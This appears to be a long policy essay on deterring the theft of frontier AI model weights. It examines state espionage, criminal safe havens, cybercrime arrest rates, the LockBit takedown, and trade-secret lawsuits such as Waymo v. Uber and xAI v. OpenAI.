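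John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division when it brought the 2014 charges, has been the most prominent defender of such indictments. In his account, the 2014 indictment ended a period in which China could steal without anyone in government saying so, and it helped bring about the 2015 understanding. Defenders also point out that an indictment sets out evidence that allies can check and that officials can use to justify other measures, such as trade-secret sanctions under PAIPA. A warrant also stays in force after news coverage ends. Xu Zewei was arrested more than five years after the first intrusion he is accused of.

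Goldsmith and Williams make the stronger argument about states, because an effect that was temporary, and may partly have been concealment, is weak support for a policy of deterrence. Their objection has less force for individuals, who can lose years of their lives to a warrant, so an indictment may be worth bringing even if it never deters a government. The events of 2015 also suggest that exposure does more when combined with other pressure. China made its promise when newspapers were reporting possible sanctions and its president was about to arrive for a state visit. Beijing had responded to the 2013 report on Unit 61398, which brought exposure alone, with denials.

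### Retaliation and the spying that everyone does

Punishing a state outside the courts usually means accepting some harm in return. After the 2014 indictment, China suspended its part in a joint working group on cyber issues that the two governments had set up a year earlier. Companies have more to fear than diplomats. Feith describes Chinese antitrust officials raiding an American company's offices and telling it to drop a patent suit against a Chinese competitor, and he says the risk of such treatment deters victims from complaining. China's leverage varies widely between victims. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so a Chinese regulator can take little from them directly, but some of their suppliers and investors do a lot of business there.

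Governments also bargain over people. In February 2026 the Justice Department dropped charges against three Chinese researchers at the University of Michigan who had spent more than three months in jail in a case about smuggled biological materials, mostly tiny worms. Their lawyers credit the Chinese government, and one says he heard that the two countries were in "serious talks" about his client, according to AP's *3 scientists were charged in worm smuggling scheme* (2026). The prosecutors would not comment. The researchers were not spies and nobody accused them of stealing secrets, but their case and the exchange that freed Xu Yanjun suggest that a defendant whose government cares about him may serve less time than the law provides. There is no public evidence that this kind of bargaining ended the Pangang trial.

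The fourth premise is thus broadly right that retaliation also hurts the state that retaliates. The US government has held back from blacklisting some Chinese firms for similar reasons. But governments accept such harm when they care enough about the outcome, so the premise does not show that retaliation is impossible. The sanctions the US threatened in 2015 would have hurt American companies too, yet the threat seems to have been credible.

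States also show restraint because victims of espionage usually practice it themselves. In Broidy, the Ninth Circuit described the use of secret agents to gather intelligence as "peculiarly sovereign conduct that all national governments (including our own)" claim the power to perform. When hackers took the personnel records of more than 20 million people from the US government, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect. He added that one had to salute the Chinese for what they had done, and that American agencies would not have hesitated given the same chance. A state that reasons like this will try to keep spies out and will expel or exchange the ones it catches, but it has little interest in a rule that would punish the practice itself, because it may want to run the same kind of operation later.

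The United States has tried to treat espionage for national security as normal and espionage for the benefit of companies as out of bounds. The 2015 understanding adopted that distinction, and the commercial-activity exception depends on a very similar one. The distinction worked tolerably in cases involving pigments and wind turbines, but it is much harder to apply in China, where, Feith argues, the ruling party's influence reaches into private companies as well as state-owned ones.

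China's 2015 promise is harder still to apply to frontier AI, because the same weights can answer customers' questions and search for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. China would break the promise if its government helped a Chinese company get stolen weights and the company used them to undercut an American developer. The promise does not cover an army laboratory that steals the same weights for military use.

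## Safe haven: criminals whose home country will not hand them over

Criminals cannot claim immunity. If a hacker in Moscow stole a model from a Californian developer, American prosecutors could charge him and try him as soon as he arrived in the United States. He is protected only by living in Russia, where the police could easily arrest him but the government will not extradite him.

### What makes a country a safe haven

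Three things can help make a country a safe haven: a law against handing over citizens, the lack of an extradition treaty, and officials who tolerate crime as long as the victims are foreign.

The law is the most visible of these and probably the least important. Article 61 of *The Constitution of the Russian Federation* forbids extraditing a Russian citizen to another state. When a member of the House of Lords asked about this article, a British minister replied that it was "not an unusual position to take" and that many EU countries had similar provisions (Hansard, 1995). A country with such a rule can still try its citizens at home for what they did abroad, and a hacker gains little by staying in a country that does.

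The constitutional bar also covers only citizens. Russia can extradite a foreigner accused of a crime, though not for political views or for something that Russian law allows. But the United States has no extradition treaty with Russia, so Russia has no obligation to grant an American request. A foreign hacker living in Russia therefore depends on Russian officials choosing to refuse.

Neither of them is safe from the Russian police, so both depend on official tolerance. A government can withdraw that quickly, as Russia did with the ransomware gang REvil, which encrypted its victims' files and demanded payment for the key. In 2021 REvil used the servers of Kaseya, a software company in Florida, to attack thousands of companies. President Biden urged President Putin in a phone call to act against such criminals, and in January 2022 the Russian authorities detained 14 suspects in raids across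 the country.

Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and the case received less press coverage. Only eight of the 14 suspects reached a court, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). Four received prison sentences in October 2024, the longest of them six years according to SecurityWeek and six and a half according to The Record. In June 2025 a court sentenced the other four to five years each but released them immediately because of the time they had already spent in detention. It also confiscated two BMWs, a Mercedes and cash worth about $1.16 million. Their convictions were for card fraud, mainly against Americans, and were unrelated to the ransomware attacks Biden had complained about.

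More than three years in custody is a real punishment, but it was not ordinary law enforcement. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) describes the Russian system as "controlled impunity", in which the state sacrifices criminals it can spare and shields useful ones. Recorded Future is a security company that also publishes The Record, so the two are not independent sources, and Russian officials do not explain their choices. Still, the timing of the REvil arrests fits this description well.

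For a criminal's expected cost, this means that reach (r) has two sources. Let h be the chance that his own government imprisons him, t the chance that he travels to a country willing to arrest him, and q the chance that such a trip ends in extradition. Then

r = h + (1 − h) × t × q.

With invented values of 0.02 for h, 0.06 for t and 0.5 for q, r is about 0.05. If his government suddenly wants to please Washington and h rises to 0.3, r increases to 0.32, although he has done nothing differently. The penalty at home may be lighter than the American one, but he cannot avoid it by not travelling.

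### How often cybercrime leads to an arrest

The best-known estimate of the arrest rate for cybercrime comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the American think tank Third Way. It compared arrests with the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2016. State and local police made 581 arrests and the Secret Service made 251. The FBI no longer published its figure, so the report assumed that the FBI had made about as many arrests as in the two previous years (105 and 49). This gives roughly 900 arrests, or 0.3 per cent of complaints. Only about one victim in six reports a cybercrime, so the report put the effective rate closer to 0.05 per cent. By comparison, American police solved about 18 per cent of reported property crimes in 2016.

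The newest official figures, in the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*, show 55,576 recorded offences under the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against hacking, and 61 that ended in a charge or summons. *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves these offences out because the police were moving to a new reporting system.

| Estimate | Incidents | Arrests or charges | Rate |
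|---|---|---|---|
| United States 2016, complaints | 298,728 | About 900 arrests | 0.3% |
| United States 2016, adjusted for unreported crime | About 1.8 million | About 900 arrests | 0.05% |
| England and Wales, year to March 2024, recorded offences | 40,832 | 147 charges | 0.36% |
| England and Wales, year to March 2025, recorded offences | 55,576 | 61 charges | 0.11% |
| England and Wales, year to March 2025, survey estimate | About 692,000 | 61 charges | 0.009% |

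The last row replaces recorded offences with an Office for National Statistics estimate, based on a survey of the public about their experience of crime. This substitution alone lowers the rate by a factor of 12. The comparison is rough because a survey of individuals misses attacks on businesses. The Cyber Helpline, a British charity, estimates that about a third of cybercrime victims go to the police, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Justice System Failing Cybercrime Victims, Cyber Helpline Finds*. Applied to the 61 charges, that estimate would give a rate of 0.04 per cent, four times the survey-based figure. But the charity defines cybercrime more broadly, including stalking and harassment.

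The count of arrests and charges also has problems. The British charges may relate to offences from earlier years. The national fraud bureau also screened out most reports for lack of a viable lead, and passed only 2,202 hacking offences to local forces in the year to March 2025. The American figure compares arrests for hacking with complaints about all internet crime, including fraud, and improving it would require better records. National Academies' *Report Calls for Creation of National Information Clearinghouse for Cybercrime Data* (2025) proposes collecting these records in one place and having the FBI classify cybercrimes in a new way.

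These rates divide offenders by incidents, so they do not give the chance that a given hacker goes to prison. If police arrested all five members of a gang that had attacked 1,000 companies, the arrest rate by this method would be 0.5 per cent. And if each attack carried an independent 0.05 per cent risk of arrest, somebody who made 1,000 attacks would have a 39 per cent chance of being arrested at least once, while a thief who stole one model in a single attack and then stopped would face only the 0.05 per cent risk.

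The theft of a frontier model would also attract far more investigators than the theft of an email password, so the chances of detection (d) and attribution (a) should be higher than these figures suggest. But more investigators would do little to raise r. The official rates cover both hackers within easy reach of the police and hackers in Russia, and the rate for those in Russia must be lower than the average.

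### Leaving home

Police caught Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of REvil, at the Polish border in 2021, and his extradition to the United States took another year. He pleaded guilty to 11 counts and in May 2024 received almost 14 years in prison and an order to repay $16 million (Jones, 2025). His sentence is about four times as long as the gang members in Russia spent in custody before their release in June 2025.

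A criminal who learns from this stays at home, but that limits what he can do with his money. If he has millions in cryptocurrency and a warrant against him, he can spend the money in only a few countries for as long as the warrant lasts. He suffers this loss once he is identified, even if he never goes to prison, so it belongs to the exposure cost (E).

Criminals who do end up in an American prison may be sent home early in a prisoner exchange. On 1 August 2024 Russia, the United States and several other countries exchanged 24 prisoners in Ankara. Russia released the American reporter Evan Gershkovich, among others, and two of the men it received had been in American prisons for computer crimes. Roman Seleznev, the son of a Russian member of parliament, had served about ten years of a 27-year sentence for stealing and selling payment-card data. Vladislav Klyushin had served less than three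 and a half years of a nine-year sentence for trading on company results that hackers had stolen before publication. Both had been caught abroad, Seleznev in the Maldives and Klyushin in Switzerland.

Each of them served a little over a third of his sentence. Such exchanges weaken the threat only a little. If one convicted hacker in five could expect an exchange (an invented share, and surely too high for people without connections), the average time served would fall by about 13 per cent. That reduction is small compared with the difference between an r of 0.05 and an r of 0.8.

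### LockBit before and after February 2024

Police cannot count on every gang leader travelling to a country that would arrest them. In 2024 they tried to damage LockBit itself, then one of the most active ransomware groups, while its leader stayed in Russia. The UK government held LockBit responsible for a quarter of ransomware attacks worldwide in the previous year.

LockBit worked like a franchise. The operator wrote the software and ran the website, while partners, called affiliates, broke into companies, encrypted their files and negotiated the ransom. Gray, Manatova and colleagues report in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* that affiliates kept about 80 per cent of the ransom and sent the rest to the operator, who alone could decrypt the files. Affiliates therefore had to trust the operator to deliver the key, and victims had to trust that paying would get their files back.

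On 20 February 2024 police forces from several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, announced Operation Cronos against LockBit. They had seized 34 servers, 200 cryptocurrency accounts and 1,000 decryption keys, and had arrested two affiliates. The National Crime Agency also obtained LockBit's source code and information on 194 affiliates, and took over the site where the group published victims' data. On 7 May the authorities named LockBit's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and offered $10 million for information leading to his capture. Britain, the United States and Australia froze any assets he had in their countries and banned him from entering.

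The asset freeze matters even if Khoroshev kept no money in those countries, because it makes it illegal for companies there to pay him. A victim would pay the affiliate first, but Khoroshev was due part of the ransom, and a company's lawyers would find that hard to ignore.

Police also tried to turn the partners against each other. They disclosed that 119 affiliates had begun negotiating with victims and that 39 of these appeared never to have received a ransom (The Hacker News, 2024). According to Trend Micro, a security company, the two leading Russian-language crime forums had recently banned Khoroshev's account for his behaviour towards other criminals, so he could not use them to reassure his affiliates.

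| Measure | Before the operation | After the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly attacks in the UK | Baseline | 73% lower by May 2024 |
| Affiliates | 194 identified | 69 active by May 2024; 75 accounts on the new system by April 2025 |
| Affiliates who built attacks and received a ransom | 80 of 148 | Apparently 10 of 54 |
| Ransoms paid through the new system | Not applicable | 18 in 132 days |

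The 73 per cent comes from the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, and the figure of 69 affiliates from GBHackers (2024). The later numbers come from a LockBit database covering December 2024 to April 2025, which somebody stole and published on 7 May 2025, exactly a year after Khoroshev was named. Without the database, LockBit would have looked healthier than it was, because the group had filled its new website with old victims and other gangs' attacks.

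Gray and colleagues report a steeper fall, from 54 per cent of compromised victims paying before the operation to 11.5 per cent afterwards. But the two percentages seem to measure different things. The 54 per cent matches the share of attack-building affiliates who received a ransom (80 of 148), while the 11.5 per cent matches the share of targeted companies that paid (18 of 156). Counting affiliates in both periods gives a fall from 54 to 19 per cent, about threefold rather than nearly fivefold. Some of that fall may be due to the shorter second period, which gave new affiliates only 132 days to collect. Khoroshev's side also insists that the stolen database covered only a minor part of the business.

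Even with these corrections, LockBit clearly shrank. But one case is weak evidence about other gangs, and LockBit's affiliates could join a competitor. *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, a broader study by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, covers 29 interventions between 2020 and March 2024, including arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, seized websites and free decryption tools. Of 17 groups that were active when the authorities intervened, seven stopped, eight continued and two returned under a new name. The groups that continued usually had fewer victims afterwards. Groups stopped most often after losing their website, although nine of the 13 experts interviewed had expected such seizures to be only symbolic.

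This is encouraging, but ransomware brands are usually short-lived anyway. Meurs and colleagues cite an average lifespan of 70 days in 2022, so some of the seven might have closed without police action. Counting victims by gang also cannot reveal displacement, where an affiliate of a closed gang joins another one.

Most of the damage to LockBit also came from disruption, not punishment in the strict sense. Replacing servers raises the budget (B) of the next attack, and victims who refuse to pay reduce the gain (G). Both happen whether or not anyone knows the criminal's name. Khoroshev is harder to deter than to disrupt. He personally faced exposure, sanctions and a reward for his arrest, but seven months later he was advertising a new version of LockBit to recruits, with the promise of a Lamborghini.

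### From ransomware to stolen weights

LockBit was vulnerable because it had to keep making money, which required hundreds of victims, working servers, a known name and partners who trusted it. A criminal with stolen weights might need none of these. No criminal group is publicly known to have profited from a frontier developer's weights, so any account of how one would do so is inferred from other crimes and from the nature of the weights.

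*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post by Banerjee, who calls it hastily written, is one of the few discussions of the question. Banerjee thinks a state might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, but he doubts that many would. If freely available models are only a few months behind, the stolen one offers a small advantage. A thief would also learn little from the weights alone about how to build the next model, and one who sold public access could not match the prices of a developer with far more computing power. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model would be worth more, especially if it speeds up AI research.

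A single sale would avoid most of what hurt LockBit. A government willing to buy a stolen foreign model will not worry about breaking American sanctions, and it can pay in cash. The seller has to convince only one buyer that the weights are genuine, perhaps through a broker such as Operation Zero, a Russian company that trades in hacking tools, so a bad reputation on a crime forum need not matter. The sale could also be over in weeks, whereas police seized LockBit's servers almost four and a half years after its software first appeared in September 2019.

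A criminal's safety at home depends partly on who buys the model he stole. If Recorded Future is right that protection in Russia depends on political value, selling a frontier model to his own government makes him safer, while selling it to another government may lose him his haven. His own government could also take the weights without paying, since he couldn't go to court over it.

A distant threat of prison can do little to deter a sale of this size, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the weights would fetch $100 million, the theft has a 5 per cent chance of success and the operation costs $1 million. The expected gain is $5 million, or $4 million after costs, so only an expected penalty worth more than $4 million would deter the thief. With the chances assumed earlier for a sheltered criminal (0.6 for detection, 0.5 for attribution and 0.05 for reach), and if exposure itself did him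 no harm, the penalty would have to be as bad for him as losing $267 million. Better security that cut his chance of success to 1 per cent would leave no expected profit, even if he feared nothing. All of these values except Banerjee's price are assumptions, but the penalty needed to deter him stays enormous unless reach improves a great deal.

Extortion would expose the thief to much more pressure. He would threaten to publish or sell the weights unless the developer paid, much as ransomware gangs threaten to publish stolen files. Meurs and others found that ransomware victims pay about 5.5 times as much when attackers have also taken data. But a frontier developer has lawyers, and it could not lawfully pay a criminal whom the United States had sanctioned. The thief therefore has a strong reason to stay anonymous or invent a new gang name, which makes attribution more important in extortion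 than in a sale to a state.

He also has a trust problem that LockBit did not have when it sold decryption keys. A victim can test a key, but a thief cannot prove that he has deleted every copy of a file. A developer that pays may face the same demand a month later, or see the model for sale anyway. This risk makes developers less likely to pay in the first place, especially if the gang has a record of cheating.

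A criminal might also remove the model's safeguards and rent it out to fraudsters and hackers. Banerjee's objection about price applies less to this business, because legitimate developers do not knowingly offer the same service. But the business would need servers, customers and regular payments, and police could target all of these, as they did with LockBit. Undercover customers could also help the developer recognise its model. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond in a special way to a secret phrase so that its owner can test a suspicious copy, although the test would not identify the thief.

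The same costs compare roughly as follows. All the entries are inferences.

| Use of the weights | Arrest while travelling | Public naming | Sanctions on payers | Seizure of servers and money | Partners' distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to a state | Still a risk | Weak if the buyer protects him | Weak | Useful only before the sale or against the proceeds | Weak |
| Extortion | Still a risk | Strong, because sanctions need a name | Strong | Strong only if police find every copy | Strong |
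| Renting out access | Still a risk | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Free release | Still a risk | Weak, or even welcome | None | None after release | Weak |

Penalties work least well against people who steal a model to release it for free. Banerjee imagines activists who publish a model because they believe everyone should have it, though he thinks it very unlikely that they could break into a leading developer. They would have no ransom to lose, no partners to keep and no account to freeze. Some would want the public to know who did it, and being named could benefit them by bringing admiration. They could avoid prison by staying in their home country for as long as its government tolerated them.

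## Liability and reputation: rival firms within reach of the courts

Unlike those activists, a company that sells AI models in the United States has bank accounts, customers, offices and investors who follow the news. If it steals from a Californian competitor, it has no immunity, and a court can collect damages from it inside the country. Reach (r) in the formula for expected cost is therefore close to 1. Deterrence then depends on how likely the victim is to discover and prove the theft, how much a court would take (L), and how much the publicity would hurt the company (E).

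### What the owner has to prove

Until 2016, victims of trade-secret theft mostly sued under state law, while prosecutors used the federal statute. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of that year gave owners their own federal claim. The owner must show that the information is a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. Improper means include theft, bribery and persuading someone to break a duty of confidence, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. The defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, of the wrongdoing.

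When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in 2025, it described its precautions at length to show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden's running commentary on the case, xAI said it limited access to its model code to a small group, monitored unusual downloads and made departing employees certify that they had returned or deleted everything.

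### What a court can order

An injunction is usually the most urgent remedy. A court can forbid a company to use the secret, and can do so provisionally within weeks of the complaint. However, it can keep someone out of a job only if there is evidence that the person is likely to misuse a secret, not merely because of what they know.

Damages cover the owner's actual loss, plus any gain to the thief that the loss does not already include. Alternatively, *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings* allows a reasonable royalty, which is what an honest company would have paid for a licence. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can also order the thief to pay the owner's legal fees and exemplary damages of up to twice the original award, bringing total damages to as much as three times that award. For example, if the victim lost $40 million in profits and the thief separately gained $100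 million, the basic award would be $140 million and the maximum damages $420 million.

The multiple matters because many thefts never lead to a judgment. Suppose the chance of a judgment is q and the basic award equals the thief's gain, G. With ordinary damages, the thief expects to pay q × G, which is less than G unless judgment is certain, so stealing is profitable on average. With the maximum award, the thief expects to pay 3 × q × G, which exceeds G only if q is above one third. Polinsky and Shavell made the general point in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that, to deter properly, damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay.

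A threshold of one third is hard to reach. If the chance of detection is 0.6 and the chance of attribution 0.9, as in the earlier example of the insider, and the owner then has a 0.3 chance of proving its case against the company, q is 0.16. Even triple damages would take back only about half of the expected gain. This calculation leaves out legal costs, injunctions and criminal charges, so where the law does deter, much of the deterrence comes from them.

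The Act also allows a court to seize property without warning the other side. The U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* reserves this for "extraordinary circumstances", where seizure is necessary to stop a secret from spreading. Seizure could help against an engineer about to leave the country with a hard drive, but it would be much less useful against an AI company that has already copied the files to several data centres.

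The last tool is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents and answer questions under oath. It can expose things the plaintiff never suspected. But discovery normally begins only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, and surviving that motion has been the main obstacle in AI cases.

### Criminal liability, and a comparison with Europe

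Under American law, prosecutors can charge a company if an employee steals a secret in the course of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The maximum fine for ordinary trade-secret theft is the greater of $5 million or three times the secret's value to the company, including the research costs it avoided. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and three times that cost alone would be $234 million. Managers are personally liable if they knew of the theft and took part in it or arranged it.

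Prosecutors can often bring other charges. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* mentions computer fraud and wire fraud, and notes that trade-secret theft can also support a racketeering case. Ticketmaster faced computer and wire fraud charges after its staff used passwords from a competitor's former employee to look into the competitor's systems. In December 2020 it agreed to pay a $10 million fine under a deal that spared it a trial, and one of its former managers pleaded guilty. Its parent company had already paid $110 million, 11 times the fine, to settle the competitor's lawsuit, which also covered antitrust complaints.

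European trade secret law is more lenient than American law on damages but stricter on products. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 ties damages to the actual harm, taking the thief's unfair profits into account, and does not require member states to allow punitive damages. Courts can also order a company to recall or destroy "infringing goods", which the directive defines as goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. This could be a severe penalty if a trained model counts as goods, but no court appears to have decided that it does. Britain kept the directive's civil rules after leaving the EU. Its criminal law on trade secret theft is weaker than America's because English courts do not treat confidential information as property that can be stolen, so prosecutors need evidence of hacking, fraud or another offence.

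### Waymo v. Uber

Trade-secret suits between technology companies usually end in a settlement. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) cites Apple's case against the chip start-up Rivos, settled in 2024, and Waymo's case against Uber, settled in 2018. The Waymo case reached a jury before settling and left an unusually full record.

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In December 2015 he downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files. He resigned the next month without notice and founded a self-driving truck company, Otto, which Uber bought in 2016 for a reported $680 million. Before signing, Uber hired a forensic firm to examine the devices of Otto's founders and promised to cover some of the claims Google might bring against them.

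Waymo got its best early clue in December 2016, when a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email. The email contained a drawing of Uber's lidar, the laser sensor that maps a car's surroundings, and the circuit board looked like Waymo's own. Waymo sued in February 2017. Levandowski invoked his right not to incriminate himself.

On 11 May Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from its lidar work. He found strong evidence that Levandowski had taken the files and that Uber knew or should have known, but much less evidence that they had ended up in Uber's designs. He did not halt the programme. He also referred the matter to federal prosecutors, and Uber fired Levandowski later that month.

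Uber tried for much of that summer to keep the forensic firm's report secret, but failed. In November prosecutors told Alsup about a letter from a former Uber security employee, who alleged that the company had a unit for obtaining competitors' secrets. Uber had not handed the letter over, and Alsup postponed the trial. Waymo had setbacks too. It took only eight of its original 120-plus alleged secrets to trial, and Alsup excluded the expert behind its damages claim of about $1.9 billion.

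The companies settled on the fifth day of the trial, in February 2018. Uber promised not to use Waymo's confidential information and gave it 0.34 per cent of Uber's shares. That stake was worth $245 million at the $72 billion valuation used for the deal, but about $163 million at the $48 billion valuation at which SoftBank had just bought shares from existing shareholders.

| | Uber | Levandowski |
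|---|---|---|
| Work | Lost an engineer it had bought a company to get; kept its programme | Lost his job |
| Money | Shares worth $163–245 million, plus legal costs | A $179 million arbitration award to Google, then bankruptcy |
| Criminal law | No charges | A guilty plea and a prison sentence, then a pardon |

Google's award against Levandowski was for breaches of his employment contract, not for the stolen files, but it arose from the same departure. He and Uber then fought for nearly two years over whether Uber's promise to protect him covered the award. Uber gave up a third of one per cent of its equity, while Levandowski owed more than he had. An engineer who expected his outcome should not consider a theft worth the risk, but a company that expected Uber's might, if the secret could save it a few years in a market worth billions.

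The scandal's effect on Uber's reputation is harder to judge, because nobody can separate it from the effects of the sexual harassment accusations and the chief executive's departure in the same year, 2017. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, but the scandal probably mattered much less to that sale than the death of a pedestrian hit by one of the unit's test cars in March 2018.

### xAI v. OpenAI

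The first major trade-secret suit between frontier developers has gone badly for xAI, the plaintiff. The dispute began with Xuechen Li, one of the company's first engineers, whom xAI sued in August 2025, a month before it sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li quit three days after selling about $7 million in shares and later admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets. Li has since denied wrongdoing.

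The complaint against OpenAI described eight departures in quick succession. Li had allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. Another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied code to his own device, and both had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI replied in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that xAI had never alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or knew about the secrets.

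Judge Rita Lin agreed in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) reported. In some states, an employer can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. Lin's ruling follows from California's rejection of this doctrine, which would work like a ban on joining competitors, and the state does not allow such bans. Possessing a secret is not enough either, so xAI needed facts showing that OpenAI asked for the material, received it or used it.

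xAI's early success against Li made this harder. It had obtained an emergency order keeping him out of any role at OpenAI until it had confirmed the deletion of its files, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. As Beck Reed Riden point out, a man who never started work at OpenAI could hardly have used the code there.

xAI asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, and told the company that it should have looked into the facts before suing (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) covers the order). The new complaint, filed in March, concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and wanted what he knew. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. Employers routinely ask candidates about their past work,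 she reasoned, and doing so does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, adds that she also found no sign that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential.

xAI has appealed. In the opening brief, which MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) summarises, it argues that the decision sets an impossible standard, "supplying a roadmap for bad actors to evade liability". There is something to this. A careful company could hire the people, ask open questions, put nothing in writing and wait. But the opposite rule would also be costly, because any developer could then drag a competitor through discovery whenever a few engineers changed jobs. And OpenAI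 may simply have done nothing wrong, since no court has found that it received a single file.

### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees on 10 July 2026. The employees are the engineer Chang Liu and the designer Tang Tan, who now runs OpenAI's hardware work. The case concerns consumer devices, not AI models, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans* notes, but it shows how differently a suit can go when the plaintiff can point to someone who took a job at the rival firm.

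In its complaint, Apple (2026) alleges a pattern of theft by OpenAI employees who used to work at Apple. It later submitted evidence that Liu, a former employee, had kept an Apple laptop and, Apple says, used its secrets at OpenAI. MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) describes OpenAI's response, which included messages from Apple employees asking Liu for help finding files weeks after he had left. OpenAI denies any theft and says that Apple's lawyers sent their first warning to the wrong person.

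Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI in October to produce some documents early and called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. At a hearing on 14 October, he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed information while the case continues, and agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. The judge can enforce the promise, which gives Apple most of what it wanted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*, a Bloomberg report. Davila was reluctant to order a broader inspection of devices, which he called a "huge ask".

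OpenAI has since accused Apple, in turn, of stealing trade secrets. It says that an employee who came from Apple, stayed six months and went back had sent more than a hundred confidential files to his personal accounts. Apple said in October that it had found no evidence for the accusation. OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*.

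A smaller hardware company, iyO, also has claims pending. It says one of its managers downloaded 33 secret files shortly before a dinner with Tan in 2024. iyO won an injunction in April 2026, but the order rests on trademark law and only stops OpenAI from using the name "io", according to MacTech's *Federal Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI* (2026), which relies largely on iyO's own account.

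| Suit | Alleged secrets | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Li (August 2025) | Chatbot source code | Still pending in June 2026, after an early order against Li |
| xAI v. OpenAI (September 2025) | Source code, training methods, data-centre plans | Dismissed June 2026; appeal pending |
| iyO v. OpenAI (secrets claim added March 2026) | Device designs | Pending; injunction on the name only |
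| Apple v. OpenAI (July 2026) | Device designs, manufacturing, suppliers | Enforceable promise in October; counterclaims in November; trial no earlier than July 2027 |

The trial date comes from AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). None of these cases has yet produced a finding that one AI developer used another's secret in a model.

### Whether reputation deters

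There is good evidence that some kinds of misconduct badly damage a company's reputation. The standard way to measure the damage is an event study. Researchers compare the company's share price on the days the market learned of the misconduct with what the wider market's movements would predict, and convert the gap into dollars. They then subtract fines, legal costs and other identifiable losses. The remainder is their estimate of lost reputation, meaning the sales, credit and goodwill that investors no longer expect.

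In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. For every dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar when the truth came out, another 36 cents in expected penalties and $2.71 in reputation. If stealing from a competitor had the same effect, the reputational loss would far exceed the legal penalties, and companies would hardly need trade-secret law to deter it.

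But false accounts deceive the investors who set the share price. Armour, Mayer and Polo tested whether reputational losses depend on who was harmed in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), using penalties imposed by British financial regulators. The regulators generally announced a case only once it was finished, so the market received most of the news at once. When a company had harmed its customers or investors, its reputational losses were nearly nine times the fine. When it had harmed outsiders, the researchers found no such loss. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly reached a similar result for American environmental violations in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). The companies' shares fell, but only by roughly the size of the legal penalties.

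The likely explanation is that people punish a company when they learn how it may treat them. Customers overcharged by a bank go elsewhere, but customers who hear that an AI developer stole from a competitor may only conclude that its next model will be better. On this evidence, a company that steals from a rival probably suffers little reputational loss.

None of these studies isolates trade-secret theft, though, and AI might differ because businesses upload contracts, code and medical records to AI models. They may reasonably wonder whether a developer that steals a competitor's files would respect theirs. Suppliers and partners could have the same worry, and Apple was already OpenAI's partner when it accused the company of theft. The effect would be stronger for developers that depend on business customers than for those that sell mainly to the public.

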